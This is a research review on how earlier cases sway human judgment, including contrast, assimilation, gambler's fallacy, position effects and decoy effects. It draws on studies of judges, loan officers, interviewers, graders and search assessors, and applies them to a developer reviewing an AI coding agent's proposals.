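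The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 American judges. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and the judges hear them roughly in the order they were filed. The overall effect is tiny partly because many judges grant or deny almost every application from certain countries, so the previous case can rarely change their decision. Among the less extreme judges, the effect was three times as strong when both applicants had the same nationality. More experienced judges alternated less between granting and denying, and individual judges alternated less as their careers went on. The data don't show who deserved asylum, so nobody can say which decisions were wrong.

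The loan study is the closest match in this section to reviewing AI proposals. Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran the original experiment in India with working loan officers, who averaged about ten years of experience. In each session, an officer read six real loan applications on a screen, one at a time and in random order, and approved or rejected each. The banks had already processed these loans, so the researchers knew which had gone well.

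Each session used one of three pay schemes:

| Scheme | Approving a good loan | Approving a bad loan | Rejecting any loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 |
| Stronger | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees |
| Strongest | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 |

Under flat pay, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. Under the other two pay schemes there was no clear effect overall, though officers with middling approval rates still showed one of about 5 points. The results hardly changed when Chen and colleagues accounted for whether the loan was good, so the alternation was producing mistakes. This estimate combines bad loans that officers approved with good loans that they rejected. Officers who spent longer on a file alternated less, but they chose how long to spend, so careful officers may just be less prone to alternating.

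Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so after a good file the next one really was a little more likely to be bad. An officer who had worked this out would have been right to alternate. Chen and colleagues reply that the officers believed the files were random draws from a large pool, and that anyone exploiting the pattern would have done so most when accuracy paid. The officers instead alternated more when accuracy paid less, so it is hard to believe that they were exploiting the pattern.

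A developer's incentives may be close to those of a loan officer on flat pay. Merging the retry change counts as finished work that day, while the double charges might not be noticed for months, and by then nobody may remember who approved it. The loan results suggest that a reviewer who expects to be penalised for a bad approval is less likely to let the last decision influence the next.

Baseball umpires provide the clearest evidence of error. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call a strike if the ball passed through a zone defined in the rules, and cameras record where it went to within a square centimetre. Across about 1.5 million calls, umpires were less likely to call a strike on the same pitch in the same place if their previous call had been a strike. The effect was under one percentage point on average, but it was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of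 the zone than for obvious ones.

### Comparison, or a feeling that a no is due

The gambler's fallacy could also produce all of this alternation. Comparison is the more likely cause if the quality of the previous case affects the next decision regardless of how the previous case was decided. The fallacy is more likely if longer runs of the same decision have a larger effect.

Radbruch and Schiprowski found the pattern that favours comparison. The previous candidate's quality still lowered the next rating after they accounted for the previous vote, and two yeses in a row did no more harm than one. Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. After they accounted for the previous decision, the previous case's quality had no reliable influence on asylum judges or loan officers. Two grants in a row also lowered the next applicant's chance of asylum more than one did. Compared with two denials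 in a row, the chance was 3.7 percentage points lower after a denial followed by a grant, and 5.5 points lower after two grants. The two teams therefore disagree about more than interpretation, because their decision-makers seem to have behaved differently.

Even so, Chen and colleagues can't rule out contrast. If their measure of an asylum case's quality misses much of what the judge saw, the judge's decision may be a better measure, and an effect of quality would then look like an effect of the decision. Contrast and the gambler's fallacy can also be hard to separate even in principle. If the gambler's fallacy leads someone to expect a bad case next, they may perceive that case as worse when it arrives, which is a contrast effect.

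The consulting firm's interviewers scored cognitive skills, such as analysis, separately from non-cognitive skills, such as teamwork and leadership, which let Radbruch and Schiprowski compare the effects of each. One standard deviation more cognitive skill in the previous candidate lowered the next candidate's cognitive score by 0.096 points, but the same difference in non-cognitive skill lowered it by only 0.035. This is consistent with interviewers comparing candidates on the same skill, because a general feeling that a weak candidate is due wouldn't single out one skill. Non-cognitive scores showed a similar pattern, but the difference there could be due to chance.

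Learning what standard to apply explains the effect in interviews less well, because the effect didn't fade with experience. It was also no stronger when the previous candidate's quality was clear enough for the other two assessors to agree on it.

Simonsohn and Gino argue instead that an informal quota explains the pattern. They analysed 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers at an American business school, who typically saw four or five applicants a day and scored each from one to five. The higher an interviewer's average score so far that day, the lower the next score tended to be. When that average was one standard deviation higher, the next applicant scored about 0.075 points lower. An applicant would need about 30 more points on the GMAT, the usual admission test, to offset that difference. The effect was larger late in the day, as would be expected if interviewers were following a quota.

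Simonsohn and Gino reject contrast as the explanation because it should have been at least as visible in the marks for particular qualities, such as communication, where interviewers could compare two people directly. Those marks showed no clear effect. This argument looks weaker given the consulting firm's data, where contrast did appear in the marks for particular skills. Simonsohn and Gino also tested the average of everyone seen that day, so they could have missed a comparison that mainly involved the last applicant.

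The two studies may also have picked up different biases. In the grant programme, Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the average quality of all the other candidates separately affected a candidate's rating. A rise of one standard deviation in that average lowered the rating about as much as the same rise in the previous candidate's quality, and they accept that an unspoken target for the number of yeses might explain this effect. The same interviewer could have a rough target for the day and also compare each candidate with the one before.

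The business-school result needs some caution. Gino, who obtained the data, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In a September 2023 note, Simonsohn wrote that he had partly checked the data behind Simonsohn and Gino's article, found no sign of tampering and did not plan to retract it. But the admissions office could no longer access the original records to confirm the data.

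### Which cases change sides

Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, studied people at speed-dating events, who met a series of partners and said yes or no to each. They were less likely to say yes to someone they met right after an attractive partner. Only recent partners affected the decision, which is hard to explain by a quota or by learning. Almost all of the effect came from men, and experience reduced it somewhat.

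The effect was strongest for partners of middling attractiveness. Umpires were also swayed mostly on close pitches. The simplest explanation is that context changes the decision only in cases near the threshold. Context may also shift the judgement itself more when a case is ambiguous, because the reviewer has less other information to use. Either way, borderline proposals are the most likely to be affected.

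A contrast effect would do the most harm when a proposal looks borderline because the reviewer suspects a fault but isn't sure of it. If the retry change looks excellent, the developer will approve it whatever else is in the batch, so the broken changes aren't the reason for the double charges. But if the developer has noticed that nothing stops a payment from going through twice, and isn't sure whether the bank takes care of that, the decision could go either way. The broken changes could then make the doubt seem minor.

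Bhargava and Fisman found that the effect among speed daters grew in proportion to the previous partner's attractiveness, whereas among interviewers at the grant programme and the firm it came mostly from large gaps in quality. Removing the worst proposals from a batch would therefore remove most of the distortion if reviewers behave like the interviewers, but would help only in proportion to how bad those proposals are if they behave like the speed daters.

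### Why the previous résumé made no difference

Kessler and colleagues used data from an experiment with 72 employers who were recruiting at the University of Pennsylvania. Each employer read 40 invented résumés and rated their interest in hiring each candidate from one to ten. A computer assembled the résumés from random parts, so a candidate's grades were unrelated to the name at the top or to the previous résumé. The employers had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used the ratings to match them with ten real students.

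The employers rated stronger résumés higher. One extra grade point (on the American 4-point scale) raised a rating by about 2.2, and a prestigious internship raised it by 0.9. But across 2,808 ratings, the grades and internships on the *previous* résumé had no detectable effect.

The résumé data were sufficient to detect contrast as large as that in the interview studies, where the previous candidate counted for a quarter to a half as much as the current one. The margin of error allows the previous résumé's grades to count for at most about a tenth as much as the current résumé's, and its internship for at most about an eighth.

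The name on the previous résumé did affect ratings, which were about 0.19 points lower after a white man's name than after any other. The drop occurred only when that previous résumé was weak, where it was 0.37 points. Kessler and colleagues suggest that employers unconsciously preferred white men but couldn't justify a high mark for a poor résumé, so they marked down the next person instead. This explanation is speculative, and they chose the line between weak and strong résumés after seeing where the direct preference for white men began. Here a weak item could make the next one look worse, whereas a code reviewer would worry about it making the next one look better.

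Several differences could explain why interviewers showed contrast and résumé readers didn't. A grade point average means the same thing whatever came before it, and it stays on the page while the employer decides. An interviewer has to rate someone's ambition from half an hour of conversation, with little to compare it to except other applicants. The umpires' results fit this explanation, because the previous call hardly affected their calls on obvious pitches.

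The length of the sequence may also matter. At the grant programme, contrast had faded by two-thirds by the tenth interview, and about three-quarters of the résumé ratings came after the tenth résumé. The employers also gave marks rather than yes-or-no decisions, so they had no run of rejections to make up for. Low stakes are a less likely reason, because the loan officers alternated more when mistakes cost them nothing.

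Code review resembles the résumé task in some ways. The code stays on the screen, a batch can be long, and earlier proposals don't change whether a test fails. But the loan officers also read files full of figures on a screen, and the previous decision still swayed them when their pay didn't depend on accuracy. The retry change passes all its tests, so the developer has to judge the remaining risk without a number, much as an interviewer judges ambition.

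## Do graders and document assessors rate a text higher after poor ones?

In experiments, graders and document assessors usually do rate a text higher after poor ones. The same middling essay, for example, gets higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. But in records from real exams, the effect is often the opposite, and an essay's score drifts towards the scores the rater has just given. Marking essays and judging documents are closer to reviewing AI proposals than interviewing is, because the marker reads one text after another, usually against written criteria, and can reread a text before deciding.

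### The same essay after good and poor ones

In 1975, Hales and Tokar asked college students to score the same mediocre essays, placed after good essays in one sequence and after poor essays in another. The mediocre essays scored significantly higher after the poor ones, according to *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017), which reviews this early work. Hughes, Keeling and Tuck reached similar conclusions in 1980 with essays of moderate quality, and Daly and Dickson-Markman also found a contrast effect in 1982.

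In 1984, Hughes and Keeling gave raters model essays to compare each essay with as they scored, but the contrast persisted, according to a summary quoted by RayS (2011) in *Research*, a blog post about teaching English. So a page of approved code samples might not stop the developer from comparing the retry change with the broken change they just rejected.

*Relatively speaking* (2015) shows that the effect can be large among professionals. In an online experiment, 61 clinicians, randomly assigned to three groups, scored identical videos of clinical performances. A good performance averaged 5.01 when it came after a poor one and 4.36 when it didn't. The gap was 1.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average clinician who saw a poor performance first scored the good one higher than about nine in ten of those who didn't.

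This is much larger than the effect of about 0.1 standard deviations in the interviews, but the two standard deviations measure different things. The clinicians all scored the same video, so their standard deviation of about half a point reflects only their disagreement with one another. In the interviews, it also includes real differences between candidates. The experimenters also chose a clearly poor performance for the comparison, whereas most neighbouring candidates differ less.

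Poor work may affect the rating of what follows more than good work does. Bravo and Kravitz (1996), in *Context effects in performance appraisals*, had 207 students read scripts of three instructors dealing with their classes and rate each instructor. The third instructor was average. Students rated this instructor higher after bad instructors and lower after good ones, and the bad instructors shifted the ratings more.

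Many of these experiments compare only scores given after good work with scores given after poor work, so they can't show which of the two changed the score. The good essays may have made the middling essay look worse while the poor ones had no effect, in which case removing the poor ones would not help. Kravitz and Balzer (1992) argued in *Context effects in performance appraisal* that flaws in the standard design prevented a clear interpretation. Some of their 123 students therefore rated an average lecture without seeing any others, while the rest first saw two good or two poor ones. The experiment with clinicians also had a comparison without the poor performance, so the poor performance must have raised the score there.

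The early essay experiments mostly used untrained raters who scored only a few texts, unlike a developer who reviews code every day. The results from clinicians suggest that a professional background doesn't remove the effect, but the clinicians also scored only a few videos.

### Why real exam scores drift the other way

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* also analyses a real exam, an English test from one Chinese province's 2011 university entrance exam. Over five days, 88 experienced raters scored 67,500 short essays, each out of 20. A computer assigned the essays at random, and at least two raters marked each one, which produced 146,727 scores.

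The researchers counted how many of a rater's last nine scores were high, meaning 16 or more. After accounting for the student's other English results, they found that the next score was about 1.8 points higher, or 40% of a standard deviation, if all nine were high than if none were. But raters hardly ever gave nine high scores in a row. In the more common comparison of four high scores with one, the difference was about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

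Earlier scores influenced some raters much more than others. For one rater, nine high scores raised the next score by about 4.5 points, while seven of the 88 raters showed no clear effect. The effect was weaker among raters who had worked on more exams of this kind. It was stronger among those who often disagreed with their colleagues, so a strong effect may be a sign of careless marking in general.

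Attali found the same drift in 2011 among professional raters of a large standardised test, and it was weaker when more time passed between ratings. Attali's explanation is that professionals score partly automatically. The Chinese raters were also working long days on essays that all described the same set of pictures, so the essays were hard to tell apart.

These findings conflict with the experiments less than they seem to. The Chinese analysis used the scores that raters gave to earlier essays, with no separate measure of those essays' quality. Essay raters could have both of the biases that Huang and colleagues found with faces, a pull towards the last rating and a push away from the last item, but an analysis of scores alone would mostly detect the first. Mood could also contribute. If a rater becomes more generous after lunch and gives several high scores in a row, these would count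 as assimilation, because the statistical model treats each rater's generosity as constant.

The analysis also can't show what happens after a run of terrible essays, which is the closest parallel to obviously bad proposals such as code that doesn't compile. It counts only high scores, so it doesn't distinguish nine terrible essays from nine average ones.

Ramineni used a similar method on scores from the American medical licensing exam in 2008 and found contrast rather than assimilation.

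### Lower marks for later work

The largest set of grading records shows an effect of position, not contrast. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) compared submissions by their place in each grader's sequence at a large American university that uses Canvas, an online system for handing in and marking work. Submissions graded roughly 50th to 60th scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than the first ten. The drop was 0.26 when graders worked in an order unrelated to students' surnames. Later submissions also received more negative and less polite comments.

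Pei and colleagues didn't test whether the quality of one submission affected the mark for the next. Contrast is also unlikely to cause a steady decline in marks. If the order is unrelated to quality, the tenth and fiftieth submissions follow work of the same average quality, so contrast would raise some marks and lower others but leave the average about the same at every position. The researchers suspect fatigue, and leave the mechanism to laboratory experiments.

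Students whose work was graded later were also more likely to ask for a regrade, which Pei and colleagues take as a sign that late marks are less accurate. This evidence is weak because they define a submission's place by the latest change to its grade. If a student complains and the grader changes the mark, the submission moves towards the end of the sequence, so some of the complaints may have caused the late places. The evidence for the drop in marks is stronger. Weak students might hand work in late and so have it marked late, but removing the last tenth of submissions to arrive only reduced the drop to 0.18. According to Pei and colleagues, smaller studies, including Goldbach, Sickmann and Pitz (2022), in *Sequential decision bias*, had found no significant link between place and score.

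Canvas sorts submissions alphabetically unless the grader changes the setting, so graders tend to reach the same students last. KQED reports that students with surnames from U to Z lose about 0.6 points out of 100.

An experiment on AI proposals could easily confound a proposal's position in the batch with the quality of the proposals around it. If the broken changes always came first, the retry change would always come late, and fatigue could alter the decision even if reviewers never compared the changes. The direction of that effect isn't obvious either, because a tired grader may find it easier to take marks off, while a tired developer may find it easier to click "approve".

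### Judging documents for search engines

To test a search engine, researchers hire people to read documents and label whether each one answers a query, often hundreds per query. Of the tasks in this section, this is probably the most like approving proposals from a queue.

Eisenberg and Barry (1988), in *Order effects*, gave assessors 15 short descriptions of documents on one topic. Assessors scored them on a seven-point scale, some starting with the most relevant and others with the least relevant. Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, say the assessors were *hedging*, avoiding very high and very low scores early on in case they needed them later for something better or worse. When the best documents came first, assessors tended to underrate them. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, report a similar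 pattern in football, where referees show noticeably fewer yellow cards in the first 15 minutes.

Assessors who hold back extreme scores early in a batch can produce what looks like a contrast effect. A very good document might get a five at the start and a seven after ten poor ones because the assessor has by then seen enough of the batch to stop saving the top score, not because the poor documents made it look better. This hedging should matter much less in code review when developers can only approve or reject, since they have no extreme scores to save. It could return if they first had to rate each change from one to ten.

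Huang and Wang (2004), in *The influence of document presentation order and number of documents judged*, ran a similar experiment with batches of different sizes. Order affected the scores in batches of 15, 30, 45 and 60 documents, but not in batches of 5 or 75. They suggested that people judging 75 documents got tired and stopped considering their answers carefully. If so, the lack of an order effect at that size is no reason to prefer long batches. People may be able to keep five documents in mind and judge them consistently, although the experiment doesn't show that.

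These numbers don't establish safe limits. As Sakai and colleagues point out, both experiments used a single search topic and gave people the documents on paper. The developer's batch of ten also falls between the sizes that Huang and Wang tested. In *Order effect in relevance judgment*, Xu and Wang (2008) still considered the evidence for order effects inconclusive. They proposed several other possible causes, including learning about the topic and reading less carefully.

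In 2013, Scholer and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the one that code review needs. They used three topics with 48 documents each, and people scored every document on a four-point scale. The first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group. People who started with low-relevance documents tended to score the remaining 28 higher than the other groups did, according to *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which tests language models for the same bias.

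This is evidence that a bad start can make later texts look better. Scholer and colleagues think people form an idea of what counts as relevant from the documents they see first, and adjust it as they see a wider range. Some of that adjustment may be sensible learning, since someone new to a topic has to guess what a "three" means. Twenty poor documents in a row is also much more exposure to poor work than four broken changes scattered through a batch.

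A single document can be enough to affect how assessors rate the next one, though. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) chose a target document for each of 400 queries from the search engine Bing. One group of professional assessors judged only the targets, while two other groups each judged another document immediately before the target. The 220 assessors labelled each document "Bad", "Good" or "Perfect".

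The direction of the effect depended on the first document's label. After a "Good" or "Perfect" document, assessors leaned towards giving a relevant target the same label (assimilation). After a "Bad" document, they were less likely to call the target "Bad" than assessors who had judged it alone (contrast).

The contrast in this result is more convincing than the assimilation. Shokouhi and colleagues sorted the first documents by the assessors' own labels, so differences in strictness between assessors could look like assimilation. Generous assessors would tend to label both documents "Good", and strict ones would tend to label both "Bad". These differences can't explain the contrast, because they would make "Bad" *more* common after "Bad", and the researchers found the opposite.

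The same article suggests why it found assimilation while Scholer found contrast. Twenty documents can change what an assessor expects from the whole topic, and so change the standard the assessor applies. One good document is not enough to do that, but it may lead the assessor to expect the next one to be good too.

### What decides the direction

Sports judges' scores can shift toward the previous competitor's score or away from it. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnasts tended to score higher when the previous gymnast had scored well, with a correlation of 0.31 after Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner allowed for the running order. Robin Kramer found the reverse in Olympic synchronised diving, where divers did better after a low-scoring dive. Kramer discusses both results in PsyPost's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* (2017), and describes an experiment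 in which people gave two gymnasts more similar scores if they believed the gymnasts came from the same country, and scores further apart if they believed the gymnasts came from different countries.

Whether people choose between two answers or give marks on a scale doesn't explain why some studies find contrast and others find assimilation. The Conversation describes a 2016 study in which people called faces either attractive or unattractive, and their answers showed assimilation. Bhargava and Fisman's speed daters also chose between two answers, yes or no, but their choices showed contrast. Essay raters gave marks on a scale in both the experiments and the Chinese exam, but the results were opposite.

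It may matter more whether people rate the earlier item or only look at it. In a 2021 study that The Conversation also describes, people looked at one face without rating it, then rated the next, and their ratings showed contrast. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues. But Hales and Tokar's students scored the earlier essays and the Bing assessors labelled the earlier document, yet both groups still showed contrast after poor items. So rating the earlier item doesn't always reverse the effect. A developer has to judge each broken change to reject it, which could weaken the contrast without removing it.

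Most of the results fit the idea that the size of the quality gap affects whether raters show contrast or assimilation. Researchers in the essay experiments deliberately put middling essays next to clearly good or poor ones and found contrast. The Chinese raters read thousands of similar essays and showed assimilation. The Bing assessors showed both effects, depending on whether the first document was relevant or useless, as Schwarz and Bless predict.

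This explanation does not easily account for Olympic diving, where judges showed contrast even though the divers are all very good. Kramer guesses that diving judges train themselves to spot tiny differences between the two partners in a pair, and then look for differences between pairs as well. Radbruch and Schiprowski made a similar argument about interviewers. A code reviewer who is looking for faults may therefore be more prone to contrast than one who is skimming.

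Some of the assimilation in observational data may not be a bias at all. Neighbouring items are often alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge. Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues (2024), in *Hungry Professors*, examined more than 14,000 oral law exams at the University of Lausanne, where the administration assigned the slots more or less at random. They tested whether a student's grade depended on the average of the three grades before it. The answer changed as they accounted for more of the differences between exams:

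| Differences accounted for | Rise in grade per extra point in the last three |
|---|---|
| Place in the sequence only | 0.46 |
| Also the year or level of study | 0.29 |
| Student, professor, exam and date | 0.05 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the apparent assimilation disappeared. Much of it had arisen because, for example, first-year students got lower grades and sat their exams next to other first-years. Grades also fell slightly over the day in the raw data, but this trend disappeared when Bergonzoli and colleagues accounted for the level of study, because the later exams included more Bachelor students.

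Random assignment protects the Chinese essay scores from this problem, but many other records lack that protection, and logs of AI proposals probably would too. An agent that misunderstands a request may produce several broken changes in a row, so rejections would cluster. The log would then seem to show assimilation, even if each broken change made the developer more likely to approve the retry change.

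## When does adding a worse option make a flawed option more likely to be chosen?

A worse option makes a flawed one more likely to be chosen mostly when a reviewer has to pick one option from several, finds the serious candidates hard to compare, and can easily see that the added option is a poorer version of the flawed one. In the experiment most like AI review, people were nearly three times as likely to rank a wrong document first when a poorer version of it was on the same screen. This decoy effect often disappears when people choose between real things instead of rows of numbers, and it sometimes reverses.

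Suppose the coding agent shows the developer two fixes for failed payments, and the developer scores each out of ten for correctness and readability. The retry change gets 6 for correctness and 9 for readability. The 6 is too high, because the developer hasn't noticed the double charge. The ninety-line fix, which gives every payment its own number, gets 9 for correctness and 5 for readability. Each fix scores higher on one criterion, so the choice depends on how the developer weighs correctness against readability.

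Now the agent adds a clumsier version of the retry change, which scores 4 and 7. It's worse than the retry change on both scores, but still easier to read than the ninety-line fix. That makes it a decoy, with the retry change as its target and the ninety-line fix as the competitor. Nobody should want the decoy, so adding it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. If it leads more developers to pick the retry change, more customers will pay twice.

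### The original experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets. Each option had only two attributes. For example, one beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a third beer that cost $1.80 and was rated 40.

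Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons, and the average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy.

The result broke the rule of regularity, like the plain pen example in the first section. Most theories of choice depended on regularity, and as late as 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce described it as the only general property of choice that experiments hadn't disproved.

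It also contradicted the common marketing belief that a new product takes most of its customers from the products most like it. That is often true. If the agent offered a second *good* retry change, the two short fixes would split the developers who prefer them, and the ninety-line fix might win. A decoy doesn't split those developers because hardly anyone picks it, so the added option has to be bad enough for reviewers to rule it out.

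Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again from the same sets with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues think this difference was smaller because many students repeated their earlier answers.

The effect also depended on how the decoy was worse. This table shows the four kinds of decoy using the developer's scores, where the retry change gets 6 and 9.

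| How the decoy compares with the retry change | Correctness, readability | Average gain for the target in Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| As readable, less correct | 4, 9 | 13 points |
| As readable, much less correct | 2, 9 | 13 points |
| Less correct and less readable | 4, 7 | 8 points |
| As correct, less readable | 6, 7 | 4 points (could be chance) |

If people choose between code changes as they do between beers, a decoy that is just as tidy as the retry change but less correct, such as one that keeps resending the payment forever, would help the retry change more than the clumsier version would. Huber and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to notice that one option is worse when they have to check both attributes.

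### Why a useless option changes the choice

One explanation is that the decoy changes how large a difference seems. Suppose the developer judges each difference as a share of the range of scores on the screen. With only the two fixes, the ninety-line fix leads by 3 points on correctness and the retry change leads by 4 on readability. Each lead spans the whole range, so each counts as 1 and the fixes tie. A decoy that scores 4 on correctness and 9 on readability stretches the correctness range from 3 to 5. The ninety-line fix's lead now counts as 3/5 = 0.6, while the retry change's lead still counts as 1.

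This applies the range idea from Parducci's theory to each attribute separately. It can't be the whole explanation. A decoy with a correctness of 2 would shrink the lead further, to 3/7 = 0.43, and so should give the retry change more help, but in the experiment the much worse decoys helped no more than the moderately bad ones.

Another possibility is that the decoy makes one comparison easy. The developer may struggle to choose between the retry change and the ninety-line fix, but can see at once that the retry change is better than the clumsier version. If they compare the fixes in pairs and count the wins, the retry change has one win and one draw, and the ninety-line fix has two draws. Ariely and Wallsten (1995) argue in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space* that people look for an option that beats another outright because doing so simplifies the task.

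On this account, the decoy only works if the developer notices that it's worse. Two long code changes can differ in dozens of ways, and a developer may need an hour to work out that one is worse in every respect. Huber and colleagues expected this part of the effect to weaken with more options or attributes, because the worse option would be harder to notice.

The decoy can also give the reviewer a reason for the choice. "I picked the better of the two retry versions" sounds like a justification, and nobody can dispute that the chosen version is the better one. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this idea with 372 students who chose between beers and between cars. He promised some students that their choices would stay confidential, and told the others that the class would evaluate their choices, listed by name, and might ask them to justify those choices.

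Among students with confidential choices, a brand's share was about 24 points higher when it had the decoy than when its rival did. Among students who might have to justify themselves, the gap was about 41 points. (These gaps are larger than those of Huber and colleagues partly because they compare a decoy for one brand with a decoy for the other, instead of a decoy with no decoy.)

This could be a problem for teams that ask reviewers to explain their choices in writing, since the decoy makes the flawed option easy to justify. But Simonson expected the effect to be strongest when people don't know what their judges value. If the developer knows that the team lead cares most about charging customers correctly, they might check the retry change more carefully because they have to explain their choice.

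Research on how thinking style affects the decoy effect is also mixed. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, review studies in which the effect was stronger among people who rely on intuition or had just done a tiring mental task. A developer at the end of a long day might therefore be more susceptible. Simonson, however, expected people who picked the target to have thought harder and found the choice more difficult. Both views could hold if people are most susceptible when they are torn between options and have no good way to choose.

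An added option can have a similar effect without being worse. Simonson also found that options gained about 17.5 points on average when they were in the middle of a set instead of at one end, which is called the *compromise effect*. If the agent added a three-line patch that was even simpler than the retry change but even less correct, the retry change would become the middle option and could look like a sensible compromise. The patch wouldn't be a decoy, because it would be more readable than the retry change.

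### Ranking documents when only one is relevant

In most decoy experiments, neither the target nor the competitor is wrong. For example, a student who prefers cheaper beer to better beer hasn't made a mistake. *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) is more useful for AI review because only one option was right.

Online workers saw a search topic with three documents, and ranked the documents from most to least relevant. The documents came from collections of web pages, news articles and medical papers, for which experts had already decided what was relevant. Eickhoff built 50 sets from each collection, and each set contained four documents:

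- A was relevant to the topic.
- B was not relevant.
- C was similar to B, but matched the topic less well.
- D was also not relevant, and had little in common with A or B.

Workers saw the relevant document A, document B and a third document, in random order. The third was either C, which was similar to B but worse, or D, which was unrelated. B was the same in both conditions, so any difference in its ranking came from the third document. Workers ranked B first with a likelihood of 0.12 when it appeared with D and 0.35 when it appeared with C. A was still the most common first choice in both conditions.

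In the developer's case, A would be the ninety-line fix, B the retry change, and C the clumsier retry. If the same numbers applied, about one developer in three would pick the retry change when the third option was the clumsier retry, compared with about one in eight when the third option was unrelated.

It is less clear whether C was a decoy. A decoy should be clearly worse than the target but not the competitor, and if workers cared only about relevance, C was clearly worse than both. Perhaps they also cared about something else, such as how easy a document was to follow. Or perhaps an option can work as a decoy without meeting the strict definition, as long as it resembles the flawed option and is worse. In that case, code that doesn't compile might also make reviewers more likely to choose the retry change, if it was a failed attempt at the same fix.

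The workers may also have taken B and C as support for each other. Someone unsure what a topic means might notice that two of the three documents are about the same thing and conclude that this must be the topic. Huber and colleagues suggested something similar for beer, where people may assume that every option on the list has some buyers, and so think cheap beers are popular. A developer who sees two retry versions might think that retrying is the standard solution. Agreement between independent attempts can be a good sign, but the same agent can easily make the same mistake twice.

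Eickhoff didn't include a condition with only A and B, so the result doesn't show how much C raised B's chances and how much D lowered them, or whether workers broke the rule of regularity.

In the same article, workers' labels agreed with the experts 79% of the time when workers saw one document and answered yes or no, but 71% of the time when they ranked three documents and only the first counted as relevant. The drop was statistically significant in five of the nine groups of topics, and it was largest for one group of web topics, where agreement fell from 85% to 67%.

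Decoys probably don't account for all of this eight-point loss, because ranking three documents is a different task from judging one. Eickhoff cites research in which people were more reliable when they compared documents than when they graded each one separately. So these figures aren't a good reason to stop showing reviewers alternatives.

The workers were anonymous and earned three cents per label, so they had less knowledge and less reason to care than a developer who has to maintain the code. Eickhoff also chose the documents to produce a decoy effect and discarded sets that didn't fit. The experiment shows that a decoy can lead people to choose a wrong answer, but not how often an ordinary set of AI outputs would contain a decoy.

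Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, studied decoys in ordinary search results. In records from three laboratory studies with about 100 participants in total, they looked for results that had a similar but clearly less relevant result, the decoy, within five places. After accounting for the result's position, the task and the person, they found that people were more likely to click on these results than on similar ones without a decoy nearby, and rated them as more useful. The usefulness ratings were 0.14 to 0.36 points higher on a scale from zero to four.

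This evidence is weaker than it seems, since people may have clicked more on the results with decoys because those results were better. A result had a decoy only if it was much more relevant than one of its neighbours, so the results with decoys were probably good ones. The comparison results could be up to two grades less relevant, and the analysis didn't adjust for relevance.

### Why the effect often fails to appear

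In 2014, two groups of researchers questioned whether the decoy effect matters outside the laboratory. Kato and colleagues summarise both. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found the effect in four of five experiments that described the options with numbers. When they used pictures of fruit, descriptions in words, or drinks that people could taste, they found it in only two experiments, and in some the decoy lowered the target's share. Yang and Lynn then tried 91 different choices:

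| How the options appeared | Choices tested | Share with a significant decoy effect |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 37 | 24% |
| Pictures or words | 54 | 4% |
| All | 91 | 12% |

The 4% is about what chance alone would produce. Some of the failures may have come from samples too small to detect a modest effect, but that wouldn't explain why the effect appeared so much more often with numbers than with pictures and words.

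Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect is robust when researchers reproduce the conditions of the original studies, and that its value was always partly theoretical, as a test of how people form preferences. Both sides could be right, since the conditions that reliably produce the effect may be rare.

*No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2022) names two limits on the effect: strong existing preferences and difficulty seeing that the decoy is worse. A developer who has dealt with double charges before would strongly prefer the ninety-line fix, and adding the clumsier retry probably wouldn't change that.

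Whether code review resembles the numerical or the realistic experiments depends partly on what the developer looks at. Reading the code itself is more like tasting a drink. But some tools could summarise each candidate in a row of figures, such as tests passed, lines changed and a confidence score. Such a table wouldn't show the double charge, but it would make it easy to see that one candidate beats another in every column, which would recreate the conditions in which the effect is most common.

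In some of the failures, the decoy made the target less popular, which psychologists call a *repulsion effect*. The developer might see from the clumsier retry what can go wrong with retrying, and so think less of the retry change too. This resembles assimilation in a queue, and here it would protect customers.

### Wine, flights and films

Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, found a small decoy effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British supermarket chain. They studied pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on a wine app. In some shops, the other wines on sale were on average both more expensive and lower-rated than the cheaper wine of the pair. In others, they were on average both more expensive and lower-rated than the better-rated wine. In each case,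 shoppers slightly more often chose the wine that was better than those other wines on both price and rating, a shift of roughly 1%.

Customers who often bought wine showed little or no effect. Devine and colleagues suggest that frequent buyers rely on what they have liked before. An experienced code reviewer might similarly know which kinds of fix cause trouble, although experience did not help the interviewers described in an earlier section.

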